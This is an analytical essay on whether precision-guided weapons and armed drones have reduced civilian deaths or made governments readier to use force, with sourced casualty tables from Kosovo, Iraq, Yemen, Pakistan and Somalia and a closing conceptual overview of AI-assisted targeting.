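The available death counts come from very different kinds of research. Middle East Watch, then a branch of Human Rights Watch, gave only an upper limit for the Gulf War. Human Rights Watch investigators visited bomb sites and checked victims' names for *Kosovo*. *Operation Enduring Freedom* (Conetta 2002) estimated deaths in the first months of the war in Afghanistan. Iraq Body Count built its record of the Iraq war mainly from press reports. In Libya, a United Nations commission investigated a sample of NATO strikes. The Associated Press compiled a count of deaths in Mosul, and Amnesty International investigated deaths in Raqqa with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes.

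| Campaign | Guided share | Civilian deaths | Sources for share; deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 5–9% | At most 2,500–3,000 | GAO, Markham and Schmitt; Middle East Watch |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 35% | 489–528 | Human Rights Watch for both |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 65% | 1,000–1,300 | Markham and Schmitt; Conetta |
| Iraq, 2003 (first three weeks) | 68% | Over 6,700 from all weapons | Air & Space Forces Magazine; Iraq Body Count |
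| Libya, 2011 | 100% | At least 60 | UN commission for both |
| Mosul, 2016–17 | Nearly all air weapons | At least 3,200, including artillery and mortars | American commanders; Associated Press |
| Raqqa, 2017 | Nearly all air weapons | Over 1,600, including artillery | American commanders; Amnesty International and Airwars |

The table does not isolate the effect of precision. The figure for Iraq includes people killed by tanks and rifles. NATO mostly attacked forces and installations spread across Libya and Kosovo, whereas Islamic State fought from inside crowded cities and stopped civilians from leaving. The amount of bombing also differed, with the coalition dropping 28,714 munitions on Islamic State in 2015 alone, compared with 23,614 in the whole Kosovo war, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Bombing Kosovo in 1999 versus the Islamic State in 2015* (2016).

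Counts of civilian harm can be badly wrong. American officials acknowledged 20 to 30 incidents of unintended damage in the Kosovo war, while Human Rights Watch confirmed 90 incidents in which civilians died. Yugoslavia claimed at least 1,200 civilian deaths, more than twice as many as Human Rights Watch could verify. Yugoslavia also blamed NATO for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison, but Human Rights Watch concluded that bombs had killed about 19 prisoners and that guards and security forces had executed at least 76. In The Loop, Narges Qadirli reports that media, officials and humanitarian organizations also gave differing casualty figures for Israel's 12-day air campaign in Iran in June 2025.

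A comparison within one war avoids some of the difficulties of comparing different wars. In the first days of the Kosovo air war, more than 90% of NATO's munitions were guided. By mid-May, shortages and cost had cut the share to between 10% and 20%. Human Rights Watch found that the number of deadly incidents per strike stayed fairly constant, although deaths per strike should have risen sharply if guidance were the main thing protecting civilians. NATO dropped most of the added unguided bombs on parts of Kosovo that were largely empty of people. In Belgrade it used only guided weapons, and the city still had as many deadly incidents as any other.

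This suggests that the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of bomb. It doesn't show that guidance is useless, because NATO kept its best weapons for the most dangerous places, where results could be worse even if guidance helped.

The guided share is also a poor measure of discrimination. Human Rights Watch (2003) found that cluster munitions in populated areas caused more civilian casualties than any other factor in how the coalition fought the invasion of Iraq. American and British forces used almost 13,000 of them, killing or wounding more than 1,000 civilians. *Disappearing the Dead* (Conetta 2004) lists only about 1,200 air-dropped cluster bombs, so ground forces must have fired most of the total, which the air campaign's figures don't include. Three-quarters of the air-dropped bombs counted as guided, even though each scatters hundreds of bomblets over some 20 acres.

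Attackers did not always use smaller charges as their aim improved, though Schmitt expected them to. In Iraq in 2003, 99% of the 2,000-pound bombs were guided, compared with 56% of the 500-pound bombs. Conetta argues that the large bombs made up for the imperfect accuracy of satellite guidance. A 2,000-pound bomb severely damages, injures or kills almost everything within 35 meters, so a near miss still destroys the target, along with much of what is next to it. The attackers were using their accuracy to be surer of success, though they could have used smaller bombs instead. The US Air Force began using a 250-pound guided bomb in 2006.

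### Targets once off limits

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that as early as 1972, guided bombs let American aircraft strike closer to civilian areas than before. The Air Force could bomb the port of Haiphong without endangering foreign ships in the harbor, and it destroyed North Vietnam's largest power plant without damaging the dam beside it. These attacks would have been much harder to justify with unguided bombs.

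In the Kosovo war, NATO's leaders at first ruled out whole categories of targets, including everything in downtown Belgrade, for fear of killing civilians (Air & Space Forces Magazine). A month later they extended the campaign to military industry, news media and other targets they considered strategic. The worst incident of civilian deaths in Belgrade came on 23 April, when NATO bombed the headquarters of Serb Radio and Television. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the station contributed directly to the military effort in Kosovo, and concluded that NATO had attacked it mainly for psychological effect.

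NATO's leaders widened the target list because Yugoslavia had not given in. Their weapons had not become more accurate during that month. Guided weapons made it politically possible to attack the new targets, but NATO seems to have chosen them out of frustration. The same allies might have accepted less precise attacks if they had been losing a war for their own survival.

In Iraq in 2003, the defense secretary had to approve any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians, but this requirement was a weak barrier. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Donald Rumsfeld approved all of them, according to a New York Times report that Conetta cites. Commanders may have held back proposals they expected Rumsfeld to reject, so the approvals don't prove that every possible strike would have been approved. They show that a government with the most accurate bombs in the world was still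 willing to order attacks that it expected to kill dozens of bystanders.

### Fighting in cities

Guided weapons also encourage attackers to use air power in places where unguided bombing would be plainly unacceptable. During the battle for Mosul in March 2017, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound guided bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on its upper floor. The bomb hit the intended building, which collapsed, and more than 100 civilians died. American military investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that Islamic State had placed inside, and that nobody planning the strike knew civilians were sheltering there.

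Without guided bombs, a commander would probably not have tried to remove two snipers from a city block by air. But the alternatives might have been no better for the people inside. Iraqi soldiers might have shelled the building, lost many men trying to storm it, or surrounded the district while its residents ran out of food. Whether precision saved lives in Mosul depends on which of these would have happened and how many strikes replaced them. A strike that kills two snipers may also achieve little if two others take over the next house and the attackers have to strike again.

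Attacks on individual leaders in cities are also limited by how accurately planners can locate the target. During the 2003 invasion, the United States carried out 50 strikes on senior Iraqi officials. Human Rights Watch found that they killed dozens of civilians but none of the intended targets. Planners had relied on signals from satellite phones, which could locate a person only to within about 100 meters. A bomb that lands within 10 meters of its aim point is of little use when the aim point might be the wrong house. The weapons' accuracy may still have made these strikes seem reasonable, because people can easily confuse confidence about where a bomb will land with confidence about who is there.

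### Strikes that might not have happened

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, the United States fired roughly 75 cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The strikes missed Osama bin Laden but destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman. American officials said the factory was linked to nerve gas production, but their main physical evidence was a soil sample, which many critics have since disputed.

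The 1998 cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan are the period's best example of strikes that might not have happened without precise weapons. President Bill Clinton was not fighting a war in either country, and sending soldiers into Afghanistan would have been dangerous and slow. But he might have sent crewed aircraft instead, as Ronald Reagan did in 1986 after a bombing in a Berlin nightclub. Those aircraft struck Libya with laser-guided bombs, and two American airmen died.

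Cruise missiles also kept the attacker safe, so we can't tell from the 1998 strikes what effect accuracy had by itself. I think accuracy and safety were probably both necessary. No American president would have fired a missile as inaccurate as the V-2 at a factory on the edge of a capital city, and an equally discriminating commando raid would have risked American lives on uncertain intelligence.

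Having the missiles did not make every strike easy to order. American officials considered further attacks on bin Laden over the next year but called them off, partly because they doubted the intelligence and partly because they feared killing civilians. Chavez and Gannon (2023) suggest that leaders also like such weapons because a president can order a particular cruise missile strike but can't control how troops enter an enemy city. They therefore expect politically vulnerable presidents to shift toward high-technology weapons within a conflict. If so, some missile strikes replace riskier operations rather than adding to the total force used.

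### Precision against civilians in Yemen

The attackers discussed so far at least claimed to be sparing civilians. *A New Autocratic Way of War?* (Bales and Mutschler, 2025) argues that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates used precise weapons in Yemen to attack civilians deliberately. The two countries intervened in 2015 against the Houthis, an armed movement that had taken over the capital and much of the west of the country.

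Their coalition launched more than 25,000 air raids by 2022. Bales and Mutschler's article about the study, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, reports that over a third of the raids hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats, hospitals and waterworks. Another 39% hit targets that researchers couldn't identify, so civilian sites made up more than half of the identified targets. Attacks on civilian sites were confined to areas under Houthi control, which supports the claim that the coalition was trying to make life there unbearable. *Humanitarian challenges and the targeting of civilian infrastructure in the Yemen war*, which uses a separate database, finds that attacks on agriculture, fisheries and health care increased significantly after the coalition entered the war.

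Bales and Mutschler argue that precision lowers the cost of destroying each target. Destroying one well or fishing boat with unguided bombs might take dozens, which an air force would consider a waste. A guided bomb makes the same attack affordable. The lower cost therefore helps attackers who want to harm civilians as well as those who want to spare them.

They think political systems explain which of these an attacker chooses. Autocrats control the media and don't face free elections, so killing foreigners does them little political harm at home. As evidence, they compare Yemen with Syria, where the same two air forces flew against Islamic State under American command and concentrated more on military targets. They also report that attacks on civilians in Yemen fell for a time after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi brought international scrutiny, and rose again when United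 Nations monitoring weakened.

There is strong evidence that the coalition hit many civilian sites, but weaker evidence that it did so because its weapons were precise. Nobody has published Saudi planning documents that compare the price of guided and unguided bombs. Some of the sites may also have had military uses. A chamber of commerce told Human Rights Watch that at least 196 businesses were damaged or destroyed in the first year, but for most of them Human Rights Watch couldn't determine whether the Houthis had been using the buildings. Comparing Yemen with Syria is also difficult because the two governments cared much more about the outcome in Yemen, which is on or near their borders.

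An attacker who wants to hurt civilians doesn't need precision, because large populated areas are easy to hit with inaccurate weapons. The Syrian government, for example, dropped crude barrel bombs on its own cities for years. Precision probably matters most for small, scattered targets such as wells and boats. Bales and Mutschler extend their argument to Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid and, with qualifications, to Israel's war in Gaza. If they are right, a bombing campaign can do little harm per bomb even when its purpose is to harm civilians. A strike on an empty waterworks may kill nobody that day but leave thousands of people without clean water.

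### Lower harm and higher expectations

Defenders of guided weapons have a good answer to much of this criticism. Meilinger's *Sanctuary from Above* presents modern air war as an increasingly efficient and humane instrument of policy, and it is hard to deny that accuracy helps in attacks that a government would make anyway. NATO dropped about 7,700 guided munitions on Libya. The UN commission confirmed 60 civilian deaths and Human Rights Watch counted 72, or about one for every 100 munitions, compared with about two in Kosovo. Neither Libyan count was complete, but even several times as many deaths would be very few compared with the area bombing of the Second World War.

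Guided weapons have also changed what people demand of attackers. On 7 May 1999, NATO cluster bombs killed civilians in the Serbian city of Nis. Within days, the White House secretly ordered American forces to stop using them, although British aircraft continued. After a midday attack on a bridge at Varvarin killed civilians, a spokesman defended it as legitimate. Soon afterward, NATO's air commander told pilots not to attack bridges in daylight or on weekends, market days or holidays. The law had not changed, but NATO's leaders could no longer easily explain why they hadn't taken such an obvious precaution. Experiments on public attitudes test more directly whether precision raises expectations.

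Lawyers disagree about whether these expectations have become a legal duty. In 2000 Stuart Belt argued that customary law already required attackers to use precision munitions in urban areas. An essay in Just Security gives the reasoning for a more general duty. The law requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm. A commander who has two suitable weapons, and knows that one will kill fewer bystanders, seems to have no excuse for choosing the other.

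Markham and Schmitt accept this reasoning only up to a point. They agree that a commander must use a precise weapon when it is available, feasible to use, and would reduce civilian harm. But they say no rule requires a state to buy such weapons, or to use them whenever it has them. A commander with 50 guided bombs may drop unguided ones on a remote fuel depot now and save the guided bombs for next week's fighting in a city. Under an absolute duty, the commander would have to use up the guided bombs where they do the least good.

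The Just Security essay raises further problems with a strict duty. If owning accurate weapons creates an obligation to use them first, a government might buy fewer. The rule would also demand more of rich armed forces than of poor ones, whereas the laws of war traditionally bind both sides equally. The essay recommends settling the question case by case. Markham and Schmitt's position seems to me the better reading of the existing rules, but the difference may shrink. They think lawyers could one day regard unguided air-dropped bombs as inherently indiscriminate.

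A strict duty to use only guided weapons could raise the threshold for using force. NATO was short of guided weapons by the middle of the Kosovo war. If it had been forbidden to use unguided ones, it would have had to slow the bombing or stop, and leaders who foresaw this might have been more reluctant to begin. The more flexible rule lets an attacker switch to unguided weapons when its guided ones run short.

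Strict procedures for limiting casualties may also make people less inclined to question the war itself. According to Utrecht University's summary of his article, Eric Bonds (2019) argues that precision weapons and these procedures reinforced the logic of violence in the war against Islamic State. *Perfect War and its Contestation* makes a related complaint about groups that count the dead, such as Airwars. They can challenge the coalition's claims of precision, but arguing about numbers may distract from whether the bombing should be happening. That is a real danger, though without the counts the coalition's claims would have gone largely unchallenged.

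### Did guided weapons produce more interventions?

The United States used force abroad often after 1991, just as guided weapons were becoming common. The Soviet Union collapsed at the same time, so the timing alone does not show that the weapons caused the interventions.

Conetta argues that American leaders held back during the Cold War because they feared a regional conflict might escalate into nuclear war with the Soviet Union or become another Vietnam. The Soviet collapse eased both fears, and the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 made intervention look practical. This explanation doesn't depend on guided bombs, except perhaps for their part in that victory, and only 5% to 9% of the munitions used in that war were guided.

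The timing also suggests that American dominance was the main reason leaders became more willing to intervene. Laser-guided bombs were effective by 1972, when they destroyed over 100 bridges in three months, and the Air Force fielded an improved version in 1976. If accuracy alone made leaders eager to intervene, American air campaigns should have multiplied in the late 1970s, but they did not. Supporters of the precision theory can reply that the early weapons were scarce and hard to use. In 1972, the base in Thailand that handled the Air Force's laser-guided bombs had only seven aircraft with the best targeting equipment. Precision became cheap and dependable only in the 1990s, so the timing weakens the theory but does not refute it.

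Several of the wars would very probably have happened even without guided weapons. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the United States went to war in Afghanistan because of the September 11 attacks. It sent large ground forces to Somalia in 1992 and Iraq in 2003, which it would hardly have done if it had been willing to fight only with accurate bombs from a distance. The United States also bombed on a vast scale in the Vietnam War, although it had almost no guided weapons.

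Dominance might also explain why the United States fought more carefully. Curran cites the historian Sahr Conway-Lanz, who argues that American forces have tried harder to avoid killing civilians since Vietnam because they have had superior technology, and not necessarily because they have become more virtuous. A country that greatly outmatches its enemies can fight often and turn down risky targets. The same imbalance of power could then lead to both more interventions and more precise bombing.

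Kosovo is the strongest evidence that precision makes force more acceptable. No NATO country was under attack, all 19 members had to keep agreeing, and several were uneasy about the targets. Lieutenant General Marvin Esmond, the US Air Force's senior operations officer, called precision and low collateral damage "a key factor in holding the Alliance firmly together". Human Rights Watch also thought limiting civilian harm was central to public and government consent. Unguided bombing might well have split the alliance within weeks, even though NATO would have been just as dominant.

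But pilots' safety, which Kaempf emphasized, also mattered. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid enemy fire. Guided bombs helped make this possible because crews could hit a building from that height. The coalition had learned in 1991 that flying higher was safer. GAO found that the number of aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day to about 1.5 after most aircraft stopped attacking from low altitude and the coalition had suppressed much of Iraq's air defense. Flying higher also made both guided and unguided weapons less accurate, so air forces gave up some of their new accuracy for their crews' safety.

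There is therefore little evidence that guided weapons caused most interventions after 1991. They probably had more effect on which interventions leaders could sustain without ground troops, most likely in Kosovo and Libya. Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen suggests that a state doesn't need to be the dominant world power to use precise weapons this way, though Saudi Arabia had other strong reasons to fight a movement that had seized power in a neighboring country.

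## The record of armed drone strikes

The United States attacked militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for years without sending large ground forces, whereas Kosovo and Libya were short air wars against governments. Researchers also recorded hundreds of the drone strikes individually, so the drone campaigns are the fullest test of whether a fall in harm per strike outweighs a rise in the number of strikes. As Walsh and Schulzke point out, militants wear no uniforms and live among civilians, so the attacker's main problem is identifying them. Drones should help because they can watch a suspect for hours before firing.

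### Three counts of the same strikes

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit, based its count mainly on press reports, along with leaked documents, court papers and its own fieldwork. New America, a think tank in Washington, kept a separate count, which appears in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016). The table gives the number of strikes, then the number of civilians killed, for each year of Barack Obama's presidency. New America's figures for 2016 stop on 9 June, and its figures for Yemen and Somalia include some attacks by crewed aircraft and missiles.

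| Year | Pakistan (Bureau) | Pakistan (New America) | Yemen (New America) | Somalia (New America) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52; 100–210 | 54; 57–67 | 2; 41 | 1; 0 |
| 2010 | 128; 89–197 | 100; 14–19 | 1; 4–6 | 0; 0 |
| 2011 | 75; 52–152 | 72; 49–63 | 12; 4 | 4; 0 |
| 2012 | 50; 13–63 | 48; 4–5 | 56; 16 | 2; 0 |
| 2013 | 27; none confirmed | 26; 3–5 | 25; 17–21 | 2; 0 |
| 2014 | 25; 0–2 | 22; 0 | 17; 5 | 3; 0 |
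| 2015 | 13; at least 2 | 10; 2 | 24; 0 | 5; 0 |
| 2016 | 3; 1 | 3; 0 | 16; 0 | 9; 0–3 |

For Yemen, the Bureau's total for the eight years is 158 to 178 strikes and 124 to 161 civilian deaths. For Somalia it is 32 to 39 strikes and 3 to 12 deaths.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published totals for 2009 to 2015 without a yearly breakdown. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) lists 473 strikes and 64 to 116 "non-combatant" deaths, excluding Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. For the same years, New America's entries add up to 486 strikes and 216 to 254 civilian deaths, and the Bureau recorded 380 to 801 deaths. The gap was smaller for 2016. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) lists 53 strikes and one non-combatant death, while Purkiss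 reports that the Bureau counted 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths.

The US government and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism nearly agree on how many people died. The government's minimum death toll for 2009 to 2015 was 2,436 and the Bureau's was 2,753, according to the Bureau's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016). They disagree mostly about which of the dead were civilians.

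### Why the counts differ

American analysts count a man as a combatant if he belonged to a group fighting the United States, took a direct part in hostilities, or was a lawful target in self-defense. They may infer membership from the work he did for the group, often using secret intelligence. ODNI denies that they treated every man of military age near a target as a combatant, the practice that troubled Walzer.

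Outside researchers depend heavily on journalists, who often repeat an official's description of the dead as "militants". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology* notes that this word has no accepted legal definition. When only one source reports civilian deaths, or when sources conflict, the Bureau raises only the top of its range, so a disputed claim of five civilian deaths becomes "0–5". This explains why its ranges are so wide, but not why its minimum for Pakistan in 2010 is more than four times New America's maximum. The two groups relied on much of the same press coverage, so they must have differed over which reports to believe, and the Bureau also had its own interviews with villagers.

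Reporters could seldom reach Pakistan's tribal areas, but the Associated Press investigated ten strikes there and found that they had killed 56 civilians and 138 militants. That is far more civilians per strike than any of the yearly averages, although the ten strikes were among the deadliest.

The US government had drone video, intercepted calls and informants, but it could still miss people. In January 2015, CIA drones destroyed a house in Pakistan where al-Qaeda was holding an American and an Italian hostage in the basement. The drones' infrared cameras could not detect body heat underground, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Monthly Updates on the Covert War*.

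Secrecy makes the disagreements hard to resolve. Columbia Law School blames the uncertainty largely on the US government's reluctance to release information about individual strikes. Pakistan's government has given several inconsistent estimates. It gave a United Nations investigator a figure of at least 400 civilian deaths and another 200 probable ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Counts also change as evidence comes in. In its review of 2012, now archived by Airwars, the Bureau listed 7 civilians killed in Pakistan that year and 68 the year before. It later raised the minimum for 2012 to 13 and cut the minimum for 2011 to 52.

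### The break-even point in Pakistan

Drone strikes in Pakistan began in June 2004. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Bush Years* counts 51 strikes under George W. Bush, which killed at least 167 civilians, or about 3.3 per strike. Under Obama, 373 strikes killed at least 257 civilians, or about 0.7 per strike. Civilian deaths per strike fell by 79%, so the number of strikes could grow by a factor of about 4.8 (the break-even factor) before total civilian deaths rose. The number of strikes grew by a factor of 7.3, and total civilian deaths rose by about half.

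But Obama was in office for eight years, while Bush's campaign lasted about four and a half. Strikes per year grew by a factor of only about 4.2, which is below the break-even point, and civilian deaths fell slightly, from about 36 a year to 32. If the Bureau's maximum estimates are right, civilian deaths instead rose from about 72 a year to 79. Either way, the extra strikes roughly canceled the gain from making each one less deadly.

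Even this result may depend on a single attack in 2006, which killed 81 people. If nearly all of them were civilians, leaving out that attack would halve the average for the Bush years and make Obama's campaign look much worse by comparison.

The yearly figures don't fit a simple version of the easier-wars argument. From 2009 to 2010, strikes more than doubled, from 52 to 128, while the Bureau's minimum estimate of civilian deaths fell from 100 to 89. After that, both numbers dropped steeply. If the United States had struck more readily because its strikes were killing fewer civilians, the number of strikes should have kept rising. Other pressures may have hidden such an effect. Pakistan protested against almost every attack, and the CIA may have run short of targets after a later offensive by Pakistan's army drove many militants into Afghanistan.

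### What would have happened without drones?

The break-even calculation for Pakistan compares one period of drone strikes with another. Judging the drones themselves requires knowing what the United States would have done without them. It might have sent commandos or crewed aircraft, or done nothing.

According to Serle, the United States armed its drones because the CIA, which had been hunting Osama bin Laden, could never pin down his location for long enough to call in bombers or cruise missiles. Without armed drones, there was often no realistic way to strike someone who kept moving.

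Suppose that without drones, other American forces would have carried out half of Obama's 373 attacks in Pakistan, and nobody would have attacked the remaining targets. By the Bureau's minimum count of civilian deaths, the drones then saved civilian lives only if the other forces' attacks would have killed more than 1.4 civilians each on average. If other forces would have carried out only a tenth of the attacks, that average would have had to exceed about seven.

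Some of the alternatives to drone strikes killed many civilians. In December 2009 an American cruise missile strike hit a camp at al-Majala in Yemen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism lists 44 civilians among the dead, 22 of them children. New America attributes 41 civilian deaths to the two American strikes in Yemen that year, nearly half of all the civilian deaths it recorded there through mid-2016. It counts neither as a drone strike. In January 2017 an American raid in Yemen killed one of the commandos and, by most outside counts, more than a dozen villagers.

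Nobody knows how many drone strikes replaced attacks like these. If Cortright is right that most of the dead were low-level fighters, probably few did, and the drones probably increased the number of civilians killed by American forces. The strikes may still have saved lives overall if they stopped enough militant attacks, but casualty counts can't show whether they did.

### How the rules changed the results

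The CIA had flown armed drones over Pakistan since 2004, but it carried out only 5 strikes in 2007. In 2008 it carried out 38, according to the Bureau's figures in the *Los Angeles Times*' *A look at U.S. drone strikes in Pakistan* (2015). The increase came after the Bush administration stopped waiting for Pakistan's permission and began to allow "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked people whose behavior matched that of militants, even if it didn't know who they were.

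In a signature strike, the attacker guesses who people are from what they do. A group of armed men traveling together might be insurgents, but in the tribal areas they might also be on their way to a wedding. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, recalled reading reports of 12 or 15 dead insurgents and thinking that nobody could know this. "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks," he said. The strike that killed the two hostages in 2015 was a signature strike.

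By the end of 2012, the CIA seemed to have given up signature strikes in Pakistan, at least for a time. *Emerging From the Shadows* (Woods, Serle and Ross, 2013) reported that civilians made up at least 2.5% of the people killed there that year, compared with more than 14% in 2011, and suggested that the CIA might be responding to sustained criticism. The aircraft and missiles had hardly changed, so the choice of targets explains the improvement better than the hardware does.

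In May 2013 Obama announced that the United States would strike outside war zones only with "near-certainty" that no civilians were present, as Informed Comment (2014) recounts. The policy also required that the target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and that capture not be feasible. These two requirements determine whether to attack at all, while near-certainty governs how to attack. Because Obama introduced them all together, their effects are hard to separate.

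Pakistan is poor evidence for the policy, because most of the fall in civilian deaths there came before it. Reprieve, a human rights group, also reports that Obama secretly made an exception to the policy that let signature strikes continue in Pakistan. Yemen is better evidence. By New America's count, the number of strikes there was almost the same in 2015 as in 2013, but civilian deaths fell from at least 17 to none. The Bureau, however, confirmed one civilian death there in 2015, of an adolescent boy. The war had also changed by then. Al-Qaeda had openly taken over the port of Mukalla, where its members may have been easier to find.

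Donald Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat in 2017, and in some places his rules demanded less certainty about adult men than about women and children. Joe Biden restored a general near-certainty standard in 2022. After returning to office in 2025, Trump lifted restrictions on strikes and raids outside declared combat zones, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The 2026 campaign has continued under this looser approach. Distinction and proportionality still apply, as they did under every earlier policy.

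US strikes in Somalia then rose sharply, reaching 124 in 2025, compared with a previous record of 63 in 2019, according to DeCamp's *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (2026). The United States had carried out at least 104 more by 1 December 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Looser rules probably contributed to the increase, as did heavy ground fighting in which American aircraft supported Somali government forces, but no new weapon explains it.

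Looser rules don't always lead to more strikes. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) reports 13 American strikes in Pakistan in Trump's first year as president and none since mid-2018. The United States still had the drones and the looser rules, but apparently no longer had enough reason to strike there.

It is now very hard to tell whether the strikes in Somalia have become more or less deadly to civilians. In 2019 the Pentagon published a report on civilian deaths that listed when and where each incident had happened (Purkiss 2019), but US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates in 2025. DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) cites an investigation by The Guardian, which found that strikes on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. There were 63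 strikes in 2019 and 124 in 2025, so each strike in 2025 would have had to do about half as much harm, on average, for the total not to rise.

### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

In 2013 Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, reported that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. He used classified military records of air strikes. His finding contradicts the theoretical expectation that drones should do less harm than crewed aircraft.

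The finding is important because both kinds of aircraft fought in the same war in the same year. But outsiders can't check the classified data, and the missions may have differed. If commanders mostly sent drones after people in villages and jets to help troops under fire in open country, drones would look worse even if they were the better weapon for any given target. The difference may also have come from training, since jet pilots had received clear instructions on protecting civilians. If so, training drone crews better could have eliminated the difference without any change to the aircraft.

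Lewis later estimated that about 8% of drone strikes outside Afghanistan since 2011 had caused civilian casualties, with a sharp drop in 2013, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. He also objected to counting people as enemies merely because they were near a known target, since that would make any weapon look more discriminating than it is.

In a rougher comparison, Airwars found that the US government's covert strikes killed about one civilian for every seven strikes, by the government's minimum count, while United Nations data for Afghanistan in 2014 gave one for every 11 international air strikes. This is weak evidence against drones. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) points out that the official figures for covert strikes also include crewed aircraft and commando raids. And by 2015,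 according to the United Nations, drones were carrying out most American air strikes in Afghanistan. The two campaigns probably differed more in their targets, and in how well anyone could investigate the results, than in the type of aircraft.

These comparisons show that a government can't assume a strike will spare civilians just because a drone carries it out, though none of them shows that a drone is inherently less discriminating than a jet.

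### Do countries with armed drones fight more?

In the American campaigns, a very powerful country fought groups that could rarely shoot back at its aircraft. Other countries have since acquired armed drones, and researchers can in principle compare how often these countries used force before and after they got them.

It is hard to tell whether armed drones lead countries to use more force, because a government that faces an insurgency or is planning an attack has more reason to buy them and would probably have fought more anyway. Ethiopia, for example, built up its fleet of armed drones while it was already at war in Tigray. Pakistan's air force was bombing the tribal areas with jets around the time it introduced its own armed drone. A researcher who counted only drone strikes would see a new campaign, although some of the strikes may have replaced bombing by jets.

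Joshua Schwartz, Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz dealt with part of this problem in a 2022 study of the eighteen countries that had acquired armed drones by 2019. They compared the amount of terrorism in each country before and after it acquired drones, while allowing for worldwide changes from year to year. Comparing each country with itself controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography or a long history of conflict. They found that terrorism fell after countries acquired drones.

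The method can't fully separate the effect of drones from a change in the threat at about the same time as the purchase. If a country buys drones at the height of an insurgency, for example, terrorism may fall afterwards even if the drones have no effect. The study also measured terrorism, not how often governments used force. Terrorism could fall because drones deterred militants or because the government killed many more of them, and only the second would suggest a lower threshold for using force.

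Changes in which countries can buy armed drones might provide better evidence. China began selling them to countries that the United States had refused to supply. If some of those countries gained access for reasons unrelated to their own conflicts, researchers could compare them with similar countries that still could not buy drones. But the comparison could not separate the effect of a drone's accuracy from the effects of its other features.

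### What strike counts reveal about thresholds

The number of strikes is only an indirect measure of how readily a government uses force, because it also depends on how many targets are available. When militants come out of hiding, a government may strike ten times as often while requiring the same reasons for each strike. It may also accept much weaker reasons yet strike less often because most of the targets have fled.

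The importance of the targets is a better measure of a government's threshold for using force than the number of strikes. A government that once attacked only senior commanders has lowered its threshold if it now attacks unidentified men because they behave like fighters. By this measure, the United States lowered its threshold in Pakistan in 2008, when it turned to such attacks, known as signature strikes. This change is the strongest evidence in the record that armed drones made force easier to choose, because the United States would hardly have risked commandos on such targets. But the drones had already been in Pakistan for four years, so they made the lower threshold possible and did not cause it alone.

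As with the cruise missile strikes of 1998, the drone strikes probably required both accuracy and safety for the attacker. The best evidence of what accuracy contributed would be records of the strikes that officials rejected and their reasons, but governments keep those records secret. If lawyers and commanders had often rejected a target because of the people nearby, then approved similar targets once they had a smaller missile, that would show that accuracy had lowered the threshold for using force, because the risk to pilots was zero in both cases.

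## AI-directed and autonomous weapons in recent wars

An air force can strike only the targets that its analysts have found. In the American drone campaigns, finding targets took long surveillance, and the CIA may have run short of them in Pakistan. Software can now propose targets much faster than analysts, and can guide a drone after its pilot loses contact with it. Armies are using at least three kinds of system that newspapers tend to call "killer robots", and each affects civilians differently.

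An AI targeting system searches phone records, images and other intelligence, then proposes people or buildings as targets for an officer to approve. With a terminal-guidance drone, the pilot chooses a target by marking it on a screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile.

### Where discrimination can improve or suffer

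Each kind of system could spare civilians or endanger them at several stages of an attack.

| Stage | AI proposes, officer approves | Drone completes the approach | Weapon selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Can combine more evidence than an analyst could read, but can also repeat one error thousands of times | The pilot identifies the target, though the drone may drift to a similar object | Works best on distinctive objects and worst on people |
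| Timing | Can show when bystanders have left, or when a suspect has gone home to his family | The pilot may be unable to call off the attack after losing contact | Civilians may arrive between activation and attack |
| Munition | Can predict blast damage and suggest a smaller bomb, but may propose more targets than there are guided bombs | A small charge may replace shelling | The user chooses the charge without knowing exactly what will surround the target |
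| Human checking | Officers may approve proposals out of habit | The pilot checks once, before the final approach | The user can check only the area, the time and the type of target |

An autonomous weapon could identify shells or radars very well but infantry very badly. The American C-RAM gun automatically shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and few civilian objects resemble a mortar shell in flight. But a man carrying a rifle might be a soldier, a policeman, a farmer or someone about to surrender.

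### Lavender and the war in Gaza

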